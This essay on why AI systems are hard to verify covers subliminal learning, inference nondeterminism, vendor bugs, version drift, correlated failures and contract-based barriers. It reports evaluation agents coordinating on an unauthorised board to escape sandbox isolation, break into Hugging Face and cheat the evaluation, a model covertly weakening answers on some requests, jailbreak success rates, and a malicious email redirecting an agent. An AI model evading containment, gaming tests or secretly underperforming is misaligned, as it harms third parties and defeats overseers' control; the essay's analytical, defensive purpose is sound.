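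An inspector might notice something odd in a poisoned document, but not in the data that causes subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In one experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the original model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. After this training, the student often named the owl as its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models.

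*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a simple account of how this can happen. Let θ₀ stand for the original weights that teacher and student share. The teacher's weights are θ₀ + εd, where d is the direction of the change that gave it the bias (with length 1) and ε is the size of that change. Training on the teacher's output changes the student's weights by u. The student's squared distance from the teacher then changes by

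‖u‖² − 2ε(u · d)

This is negative if u points partly in the direction of d and is small enough. So learning to imitate the teacher's numbers can also bring the student closer to the teacher in other ways. This explanation fits best when the teacher acquired its bias through training. It is only approximate when the teacher was instructed to love owls, because an instruction doesn't change the teacher's weights.

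It does help explain why the effect is most consistent when both models come from the same original, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports. Models with different starting weights have no common θ₀, and the same change can affect each differently. Traits sometimes pass between unrelated models too, especially when the teacher's output covers many topics, but people who read that output can often find subtle traces of the bias.

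Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) called it fragile in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. It disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes less compute because it leaves the weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in 0.9% under a different one.

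Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) disputed the explanation in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They tuned the learning rate separately for each size of add-on and found that the smallest transmitted the trait most strongly. When they fine-tuned students on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for one whose weights could all change. Other ways of restricting changes to the student also strengthened the effect, so it was not specific to LoRA. Training all the weights could also transmit the trait, but needed far more data.

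The gap between 3% and 87% matters more to an inspector than the dispute over its cause. The data were identical, so examining them could not have predicted which student would acquire the trait. The wolf result suggests that testing the student could also miss the trait if the tester used the wrong system prompt.

### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and opposes using opaque models for high-stakes decisions at all. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful to it. If it were, it would do everything the model does, and nobody would need the model. She concludes that developers should instead build models that people can read.

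One of Rudin's example models predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts none. On data from Broward County, Florida, the model was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts. It may still be unfair, but a defendant can see that it uses age and sex, and can object.

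Rudin's proposal works best when the inputs are a table of meaningful facts, such as age, income or past payments. Rudin argues that simple models often perform as well as complex ones on such data. Housing benefit is an even easier case, because regulations already set out how to calculate it. An ordinary program can work out the amount from the household's details, and officials can check every line of the program.

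The approach does not work for everything the city's assistant does. Nobody has a short list of rules that answers questions in everyday language nearly as well as a large trained model, and much the same is true of recognising objects in photographs. Researchers are trying to design more readable networks, for example by forcing most of the weights to be zero, but Barez and colleagues note that systems in use still rely on conventional designs. The city could leave the calculation to the ordinary program and use the language model only to turn a caseworker's question into the facts that program needs. The amount would then be right only if the model correctly identified who lives in the household.

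## Why can the same system behave differently from one month to the next?

Suppose the city tests its housing-benefit assistant in March, finds an acceptable error rate and approves it. By June the caseworkers may be using a system that has the same name but behaves differently, and the March results may no longer apply to it. The cause could be anything from a server fault at the provider to a new model. Some variation was already present on the day of the test.

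### Why the same question can get different answers

The software that runs a language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. Developers can switch off this randomness by setting the "temperature" to 0, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. Even then, the same question often gets different answers.

The reason is the same rounding that prevents anyone from repeating a training run exactly. Computers usually store a model's numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With only three digits, for example, the order of an addition can change the total:

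- (1,000 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4): the sum is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

In a finished model, the differences are usually small, but they can change which token the software picks when two tokens have almost the same probability.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, attributes the varying order to the size of the batches in which a server processes requests. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because the parts of a chip finish their work at unpredictable times. Batches are larger when more people are using the server, and their size affects how the software divides long sums among the parts of the chip, and therefore the order of the additions. If the server received exactly the same batch again, it would give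 exactly the same answers. But a caseworker can't control who else is using the server, so the answer can depend on how busy it is.

Thinking Machines gave a large open-weight model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

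A language model builds on whatever it has already written, so one different token can change everything after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the problem is especially pronounced in models that reason before answering, where a tiny rounding difference early on can lead to a different line of reasoning and affect accuracy. The number and type of chips can also change the answers.

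Engineers can remove the dependence on batch size by making the software add numbers in the same order however many requests it is handling. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a test on a smaller model, processing 1,000 requests took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 after some improvements. Thinking Machines attributes much of the slowdown to software not yet optimised. A different chip or software version could still change the answers. Customers who use a model through an API depend on the provider to make the batch-size fix.

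Repeatable answers would help the city investigate a complaint, because it could rerun the caseworker's question and see the same reply, though that reply could still be wrong. The city can estimate an error rate without repeatable answers if it runs each question more than once. If the assistant gets a particular question wrong 8 times in 1,000, a tester who asks it once has a 99.2% chance of missing the problem.

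### Faults in the software that runs the model

In August and September 2025, three bugs made some of Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes all three to the infrastructure that runs the models. Such bugs can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, so a hash of the weights would not have revealed the problem.

The earliest bug, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer prompts. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they distributed requests among servers, which unintentionally sent more of them to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of requests. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, their follow-up questions were likely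 to go there too, so some users had a much worse experience than average.

On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on servers that used one type of chip. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a few users who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answers.

The history of the remaining bug began in December 2024, when engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared from consideration at temperature 0. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some of the operations to 32 bits. Different parts of the calculation could then produce different results for which token was most probable. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the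 workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. Without it, that method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Switching on debugging tools could also change whether the fault appeared.

Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August, and it deployed its fix for the misrouted requests on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began. It gives several reasons for the delay:

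- Its evaluations did not pick up the problems that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.
- Early complaints looked like the normal variation in user feedback.
- The bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms.
- Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults had occurred.

An evaluation can miss such a fault because the drop in score may be smaller than the variation due to chance. Suppose a model answers 90% of 1,000 test questions correctly. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and all of those fail, the expected score falls by about 0.7 percentage points. With a fresh set of 1,000 questions, chance alone would typically move the score by about 1 point. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems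 that serve its users.

Similar problems can arise in the layers above the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding product worse in March and April 2026. The company reduced how much the model reasoned by default. A bug made the product repeatedly discard the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Engineers also told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

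Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did several kinds of test. Weeks of internal testing found no problem with the word limit, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. None of these changes affected the API, so a customer who tested the same models through it would have found nothing wrong.

### When the provider updates the model

Providers also replace models deliberately. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The first version of the paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

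The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. When they tested 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In most cases neither version checked for factors, even when it wrote out steps that looked like a check. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that the paper they examined gave no evidence of a loss of capability.

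Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include equal numbers of primes and composites, and accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The June result therefore fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well, in which the model always said "composite", but the March score is too high for a model that always said "prime". One possible reason for the mismatch is that Narayanan and Kapoor excluded composites with a factor below 30, which are the easiest to recognise.

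In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that GPT-4 still had its capabilities but needed slightly different prompts to show them. As they had acknowledged in their original article, that is little help to a customer whose product relies on the old prompts.

A city that compares only average scores could also miss how much a system has changed. On questions from an American medical licensing exam, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers were different. The June version corrected some mistakes and made new ones. Some of the difference may have been run-to-run variation. The models are now more than three years old, so these figures do not describe current ones.

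Customers can partly protect themselves by pinning a version, which means requesting a fixed snapshot of a model. In the GPT-4 case, OpenAI offered both snapshots through its API, which is how Chen and colleagues could compare them, but it kept snapshots for only a few months. This contradicts Cesarano and Monperrus's account, in which customers had no earlier version to return to.

OpenAI still lists dated model names, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", beside undated ones, such as "gpt-4o". An undated name can be an alias, which the provider can point to a different model. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* states that "gpt-5.6" points to "gpt-5.6-sol". A provider may also update a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026. OpenAI announced that update, but customers who missed the announcement could not have learned of the change from the model's name.

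A pinned version is available only until the provider retires it. OpenAI promises to email affected customers before it retires a model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it announced on 8 May 2026 that it would shut down two chat models on 10 August. Developers using some of its image models got six months' notice. If the city needed longer than the notice period to test and approve a replacement, it would have to suspend the assistant or use a model it had not approved. Pinning also does not keep the software that runs the model from changing, so it would not have prevented the bugs of August 2025.

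### Components that depend on each other without saying so

Changing one component can break another that nobody has touched. When ordinary software needs a particular version of a library, a file usually records the requirement and an installation tool enforces it. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that AI systems also contain undeclared couplings, where one component works properly only with a particular version of another but no file records this.

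The search in the city's assistant depends on such a coupling. The embedding model turns each passage of guidance into a list of numbers, which the integrator stores in an index. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the old model represented adult children as (1, 0) and pensions as (0, 1). A new model might represent them the other way round. If the integrator switched to the new model without rebuilding the index, a question about an adult son would become (0, 1), and the search would return the passage about pensions. No error message would appear, because the search would still have found the closest match.

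A prompt that produces usable output from one version of a model may not do so with the next. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 50 programming problems and told it to return only code. In March, 52% of its unedited answers ran and passed the tests, but in June only 10% did. The June version had added formatting marks that stopped the code from running. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed, while the March figure stayed at 52%. A product that ran GPT-4's answers directly would therefore have become much worse, even though the model had improved at these problems.

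A system that retrieves the wrong guidance or blocks valid answers keeps running and returns plausible text, whereas a program that cannot run is likely to produce an error message. Customers may also be unable to tell a fault from a deliberate restriction. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic released a model that deliberately gave weaker answers to some requests about advanced AI development, without telling the user. The company had disclosed this in a 319-page document and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, it apologised and said it would make the restriction visible.

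Even when people notice a decline, they may not be able to find the cause, a problem Cesarano and Monperrus call the observability gap. Suppose that, within two weeks, the integrator rebuilds the search index and edits the prompt, and the company that sells the safety filter makes it stricter. If the answers then get worse, a dashboard of response times and error messages will look normal. Cesarano and Monperrus propose labelling every answer with the versions of all the components that produced it, and watching for changes in measures such as answer length and the share of questions the system refuses. If refusals rose only in answers labelled with the new filter, the integrator would know to check the filter. Cesarano and Monperrus found neither capability in the mainstream software for running models.

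### A lockfile for the whole system

Programmers already use lockfiles, which record the exact version of every library a program needs, including indirect dependencies, so that anyone can install the same set again. Cesarano and Monperrus propose an equivalent for a whole AI system. For the city's assistant, it might record:

- a dated copy of the guidance documents
- the embedding model, and the index built with it
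- the prompt, and the answer format it expects
- the safety filter and its settings
- the exact snapshot of the language model

The file would also state which components must match, so a tool could block the use of a new embedding model with an old index. If answers got worse after a change, the integrator could restore the combination the city had tested.

The integrator could enforce most of this for components it holds itself, but not for the language model, because the provider has the only copy and decides what to run. The integrator can record in its file which snapshot it wants, but it cannot make the provider keep or supply that snapshot. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that enforcement would take either a local copy of the model or a neutral registry whose records nobody can rewrite, and customers of the large providers normally have neither. They suggest that customers negotiate contracts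 for particular snapshots, with a cryptographic record of exactly what the provider has agreed to serve. The customer would still need a way to check which model was answering.

Locking a version also preserves its weaknesses. Chen and colleagues tried a well-known trick for getting chatbots to answer questions they should refuse. It worked on 78% of the questions with the March version of GPT-4 and 31% with the June version. A customer who had stayed with the March version so that existing prompts would keep working would have remained more exposed to that attack.

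## Why do parts that pass their checks not add up to a dependable whole?

Suppose the city could lock every component of its housing assistant at a version that had passed its own checks. The whole assistant could still go wrong much more often than any one component. If a claim takes ten steps, each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

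About one claim in ten would contain an error. An agent that takes 100 steps would have about a 37% chance of finishing without an error.

The estimate for ten steps hardly depends on whether errors are independent, meaning that one step's failure does not change the chance that another fails. Ten steps that each fail on 1% of claims can together fail on at most 10%, so at least 90% of claims are free of errors. If all the steps failed on the same claims, 99% would be free of errors. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose a bound of this kind for AI agents. The bound becomes useless for long tasks, because 100 such steps could together fail on every claim.

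The bound also depends on using the right error rate for each step, and separate tests are a poor guide to those rates when each step's output feeds the next. A tester might find that the language model answers 99% of questions correctly from well-chosen passages of guidance. In the working assistant, the model gets whatever the search returns, so it may do worse.

### Backups that fail together

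Independence matters much more when one component is there to catch another's errors. Suppose three programs calculate the same benefit and the majority decides. If each is wrong on 1% of claims, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

If three programs each misjudge 1 claim in 100 and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on only about 3 claims in 10,000. But if all three fail on the same claims, the majority is still wrong on 1 in 100, so the extra programs don't reduce the error rate.

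Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The programs used radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with a trusted program's.

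Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when only about 126 such tests would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programmers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Programmers at the two universities also made some of the same mistakes.

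Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other applications. Their programs were short, with at most about 1,000 lines. Supporters of voting systems attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. They had concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it never works.

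In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They varied the agent software, the model and the programming language, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same geometric mistake, using the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

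Voting still cut failures by about two-thirds, from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But if the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that groups of three would have failed on an average of only about 0.3 tests. A safety calculation that assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the failures of a group of three by a factor of more than 400.

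### Products that share a model

Different versions of a program can fail together, and using the same model to write every version makes this problem worse. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement expected if their failures were independent, and less than 30% when one model wrote all three.

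The city's safety filter is also a backup. If the company that sells it built it on the same foundation model as the assistant, the filter may miss the errors the assistant makes. A filter from another provider would probably help, but perhaps not as much as the city hopes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though some of the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

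Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models. A grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. A city that tested its assistant this way could count errors the assistant shared with the grader as correct answers.

Sharing components can also affect people who deal with several organisations. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that products built on one foundation model will tend to fail the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If each firm ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may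 have been poor candidates whom the firms were right to reject. But an applicant whom one model misjudged would have had less chance of being judged differently elsewhere than the number of firms suggests.

### Promises with conditions

Engineers have a way of combining parts that does not require independence. In assume-guarantee reasoning, a part promises X provided that its surroundings do Y. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) writes this as ⟨A, M, P⟩, where A is the assumption, M the component and P the property it promises. In its simplest form, the argument has three steps:

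1. If A holds, M has property P.
2. The rest of the system ensures that A holds.
3. Therefore P holds in the whole system.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must issue refunds only within an authorised limit, on the assumption that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information. If the service supplies the wrong limit, the agent can obey its rule and still pay out too much.

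The method works well when engineers can state Y precisely and check it. The city's benefit calculator gives the right amount provided that the language model correctly identifies who lives in the household. Officials can write that assumption down, but they cannot prove that the model meets it. For systems that use cameras, the assumption is hard even to write down. A car's steering program might be safe provided that the vision network recognises every pedestrian, but engineers would have to specify the light, the weather and what the pedestrians might be carrying.

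Researchers have been adapting the method to systems with deep-learning parts for years. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) is an early example. The 2023 paper separates the controller and the vehicle's motion, which engineers can analyse with established tools, from the sensors and vision network, which they cannot analyse precisely. Păsăreanu (2025) points out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that surroundings also change and are hard to quantify. The paper proposes instead to divide a task into scenarios, each with its own conditions, and estimate from recorded data how the network performs in each. These estimates are then used to calculate a bound on the probability that the whole system errs as conditions vary among the scenarios. The bound can be useful, but it does not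 cover scenarios that nobody included.

Language-model agents operate in an even wider range of surroundings. Bensalem and colleagues argue that nobody can list their possible failures at design time. They propose a separate check that certifies that the agent is operating in conditions where its guarantees hold. For example, a care robot may have permission to visit three rooms, but the check blocks one visit because a clinical procedure is under way there. If the robot acts outside the certified conditions, the guarantees that depend on them lapse, so the proposal needs a reliable way to recognise those conditions. Bensalem and colleagues say that keeping the guarantees valid as conditions drift is an open problem.

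### Agents that are safe only apart

A combination can be unsafe even if every part works as its maker intended. Suppose one agent in the housing office can read claimants' records but cannot send anything outside, and another can send email but cannot read the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but if they can pass information to each other, the first can give a record to the second, which can email it outside the office.

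Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this with three capabilities. Let u₁ be reading records, u₂ sending email, and f the forbidden result, a leak. One rule connects them: whoever has both u₁ and u₂ can reach f. The closure of a set, written cl, is everything that can be reached from it by applying the rules as often as possible:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

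Neither agent can reach the unsafe capability f alone, but the two can reach it by combining their capabilities. Two safe sets of capabilities can therefore combine into an unsafe one. This cannot happen if every rule for gaining a new capability requires only one existing capability, because one of the agents could then have reached f alone.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old and presents its application to AI agents as the new part. Logicians know the same pattern, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent filing on the methods. The theorem shows that separate checks are not enough in general, but not that any particular pair of agents is dangerous.

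Spera also reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks contained a joint dependency, meaning a step that needed several capabilities at once. Joint dependencies can be harmless, as when a travel agent needs both a flight and a hotel booking before it can issue an itinerary, so the figure does not measure how often harm occurs.

The theorem is a reason to check the combined capabilities of all the agents. A computer can work out a closure quickly if it has every capability and every rule. The housing office would have to list them all, and an omission could make an unsafe pair look safe. For example, if both agents could write to a shared folder that nobody had recorded, the office might wrongly conclude that they could not exchange information.

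### When the layer below fails

Spera's model assumes that the underlying machinery works. Mihály Héder, a philosopher of technology, argues that this is a serious assumption in a system built in layers. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program always stays within certain limits. But the proof holds only while the layers below work correctly, and the program may have no way to check whether they do.

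Héder's example is a DNA computer that plays noughts and crosses perfectly. Molecules represent the moves, and chemical reactions select the reply. If the chemical conditions deteriorate, the computer may still produce a reply, but the rules of the game can't be used to tell whether the chemistry has corrupted it. Héder then imagines such a computer steering a vehicle. Even with a faultless program, it might drive into an acidic place that disrupts the reactions the program needs to work. A proof about the program would not have covered this, because the program's language has no terms for acid.

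A lower layer can also change what a system does even when it hasn't failed. Processors slow down when they get too hot, so a self-driving car may do fewer calculations in the time available and recognise an object less well. Designers can guarantee a minimum amount of computing, but they also want the car to use any spare capacity, and they cannot predict how much there will be at a given moment.

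If the car is safe with the guaranteed minimum of computing, variation above it may matter little. Engineers can also add temperature sensors and error checks, though Héder points out that no such check is infallible. For hardware decay they have only statistics, such as how many years a memory chip typically lasts. So even if engineers prove that the program never exceeds a limit, they can only estimate how often the whole machine will. A fault in one lower layer, the compiler, affected some of Anthropic's models in August 2025.

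### Parts adjusted to one another

When the whole system goes wrong, engineers may also be unable to tell which part to fix. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, made this argument about climate models, which combine modules for parts of the climate such as the ocean and the atmosphere. They argue that the modules interact so much that when a model's results don't match observations, scientists find it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to trace the error to one module.

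Suppose an ocean module makes a climate model 2°C too warm and a cloud module makes it 2°C too cold. The errors cancel, so the model's temperature is right, and correcting only the ocean module would leave it 2°C too cold. Lenhard (2018), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, attributes this kind of entanglement to common modelling techniques. Scientists use simplified formulas for processes too small to simulate, tune the adjustable numbers in those formulas, and add improvised fixes. Some of this is unavoidable.

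The housing assistant's parts could become entangled in the same way. If the search often returns outdated guidance, the integrator might tell the model to give less weight to older passages. When someone later fixes the search, the answers may get worse, because that instruction can lead the model to ignore old rules that are still in force.

The source of an error can sometimes be found. *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (O'Loughlin, 2023) collects strategies that climate scientists have used to do this. An integrator can also swap components one at a time and repeat the same questions, which takes far fewer resources than rerunning a climate model. But an overall score will not be enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) proves that diagnosing a search-based system with several stages takes at least as many independent measures as there are stages.

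### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, investigated. Several parts of the system could have prevented the crash or made it less severe:

- The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. According to *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it restarted its tracking each time the label changed.
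- With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber's design ruled out emergency braking once braking could no longer avoid a crash, even if it would have reduced the force of the impact. It relied on the operator to take over.
- Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking might have responded, but Uber had switched them off.
- The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about one second before impact.

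The assumption that the operator would be watching the road proved false. It was easy to state, unlike assumptions about what a camera will recognise. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its effects. It gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

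Uber had reason to doubt the assumption. The NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The better the software drove on ordinary roads, the less likely the operator was to be ready when it failed. Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely reviewed the recordings of the remaining one.

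The crash is therefore weak evidence about the dangers of unreadable models. The vision software made the initial mistake, but people had designed the braking rule, switched off Volvo's system and chosen to rely on one operator. Analysts could have questioned all three decisions through a hazard analysis of the whole system, including the operator, without examining the network's internals.

### Agents that were not isolated

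In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Greenblatt wrote in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

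The failed assumption was that separate sandboxes isolated the agents from one another and from the outside world. If it had held, each run would have been a separate trial, and no agent's discoveries would have carried over to another run. Instead, the agents pooled their discoveries on the message board. According to Greenblatt, within four hours they had developed a method of cheating that worked throughout the evaluation.

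A test of one agent in one sandbox could not have measured what 1,200 agents would do with shared results. This may not be an instance of Spera's theorem, since a single agent might have managed the break-in alone. But it shows that a safety case for many agents needs evidence that they are isolated. The investigators had unusually good access, with six days in total on OpenAI's premises. They said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what their report noted.

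### What strict interfaces can restore

Engineers can make the whole system safer by building better barriers. After the Tempe crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own software was driving. The NTSB judged that this reduced the risk, and the change didn't require anyone to understand the vision network any better.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) develops the idea for AI agents. The agent runs in isolation and can affect the outside world only through a fixed set of tools. Before each action, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to an agreed contract. A separate program called the Airlock checks the proof, which is easy even if the proof was hard to find, and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

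In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a travel agency's AI agent arranges a family's trip. Its contract lets it commit at most €2,000 and send a passport only to the consulate. When a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport elsewhere, the agent tries to comply but cannot prove that the recipient is approved, so the passport is not sent. The Airlock can block the action without detecting the trick or using any information about the agent's reasoning. The researchers prove that the contract's constraints hold for every possible agent, including a hostile one.

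This is assume-guarantee reasoning in which the assumptions are no longer about the agent. The parties must still trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. If a booking service charged a fee missing from its description, the family could exceed its budget even though every proof was correct. The isolation must also work, which it did not in OpenAI's evaluation. Some requirements cannot be written as a formula. Whether a hotel suits a family is a matter of judgement, so under the contract a model rates hotels, and the guarantee is only that the recorded rating is high enough. The work so far covers one agent under one contract.

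These assumptions cover much less than the behaviour of a large model in every situation, and people can inspect most of them. The housing office could use such a barrier to ensure that no claimant's record goes to an unapproved address. Its caseworkers would still have to check the assistant's answers about benefits, but the limit on where records can go would hold even if the provider replaced the model overnight.

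## How much can testing before release establish?

A barrier can limit what the housing assistant does, but the caseworkers also need to know how often its answers are wrong. Suppose the office asks it 300 questions about benefits, checks every answer and finds no mistakes. The assistant may still make mistakes, because the office could have been lucky.

If the assistant errs on a share p of questions, and the questions are independent trials, the chance that n questions in a row produce no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The office can work out how high p would have to be for the chance of a clean result to fall to 5%:

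(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate the highest plausible error rate after a test with no errors. If the test has n questions, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n. After 300 questions without an error, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%. If the true rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of a clean result. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. If the test finds one error, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n.

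If the caseworkers asked 500 questions a day, an error rate of 1% would still mean five wrong answers each day. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the office would need about 30,000 answers without an error. At five minutes per answer, an expert would need 2,500 hours to check them.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers aim for much lower failure rates, commonly one failure in a billion hours for the systems that keep an aircraft flying. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

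In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long a tester would wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. The answer was about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but they thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

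They also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from how a program improves with each repair. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the target for a 10-hour flight. Finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years, which matches the earlier figure only by coincidence.

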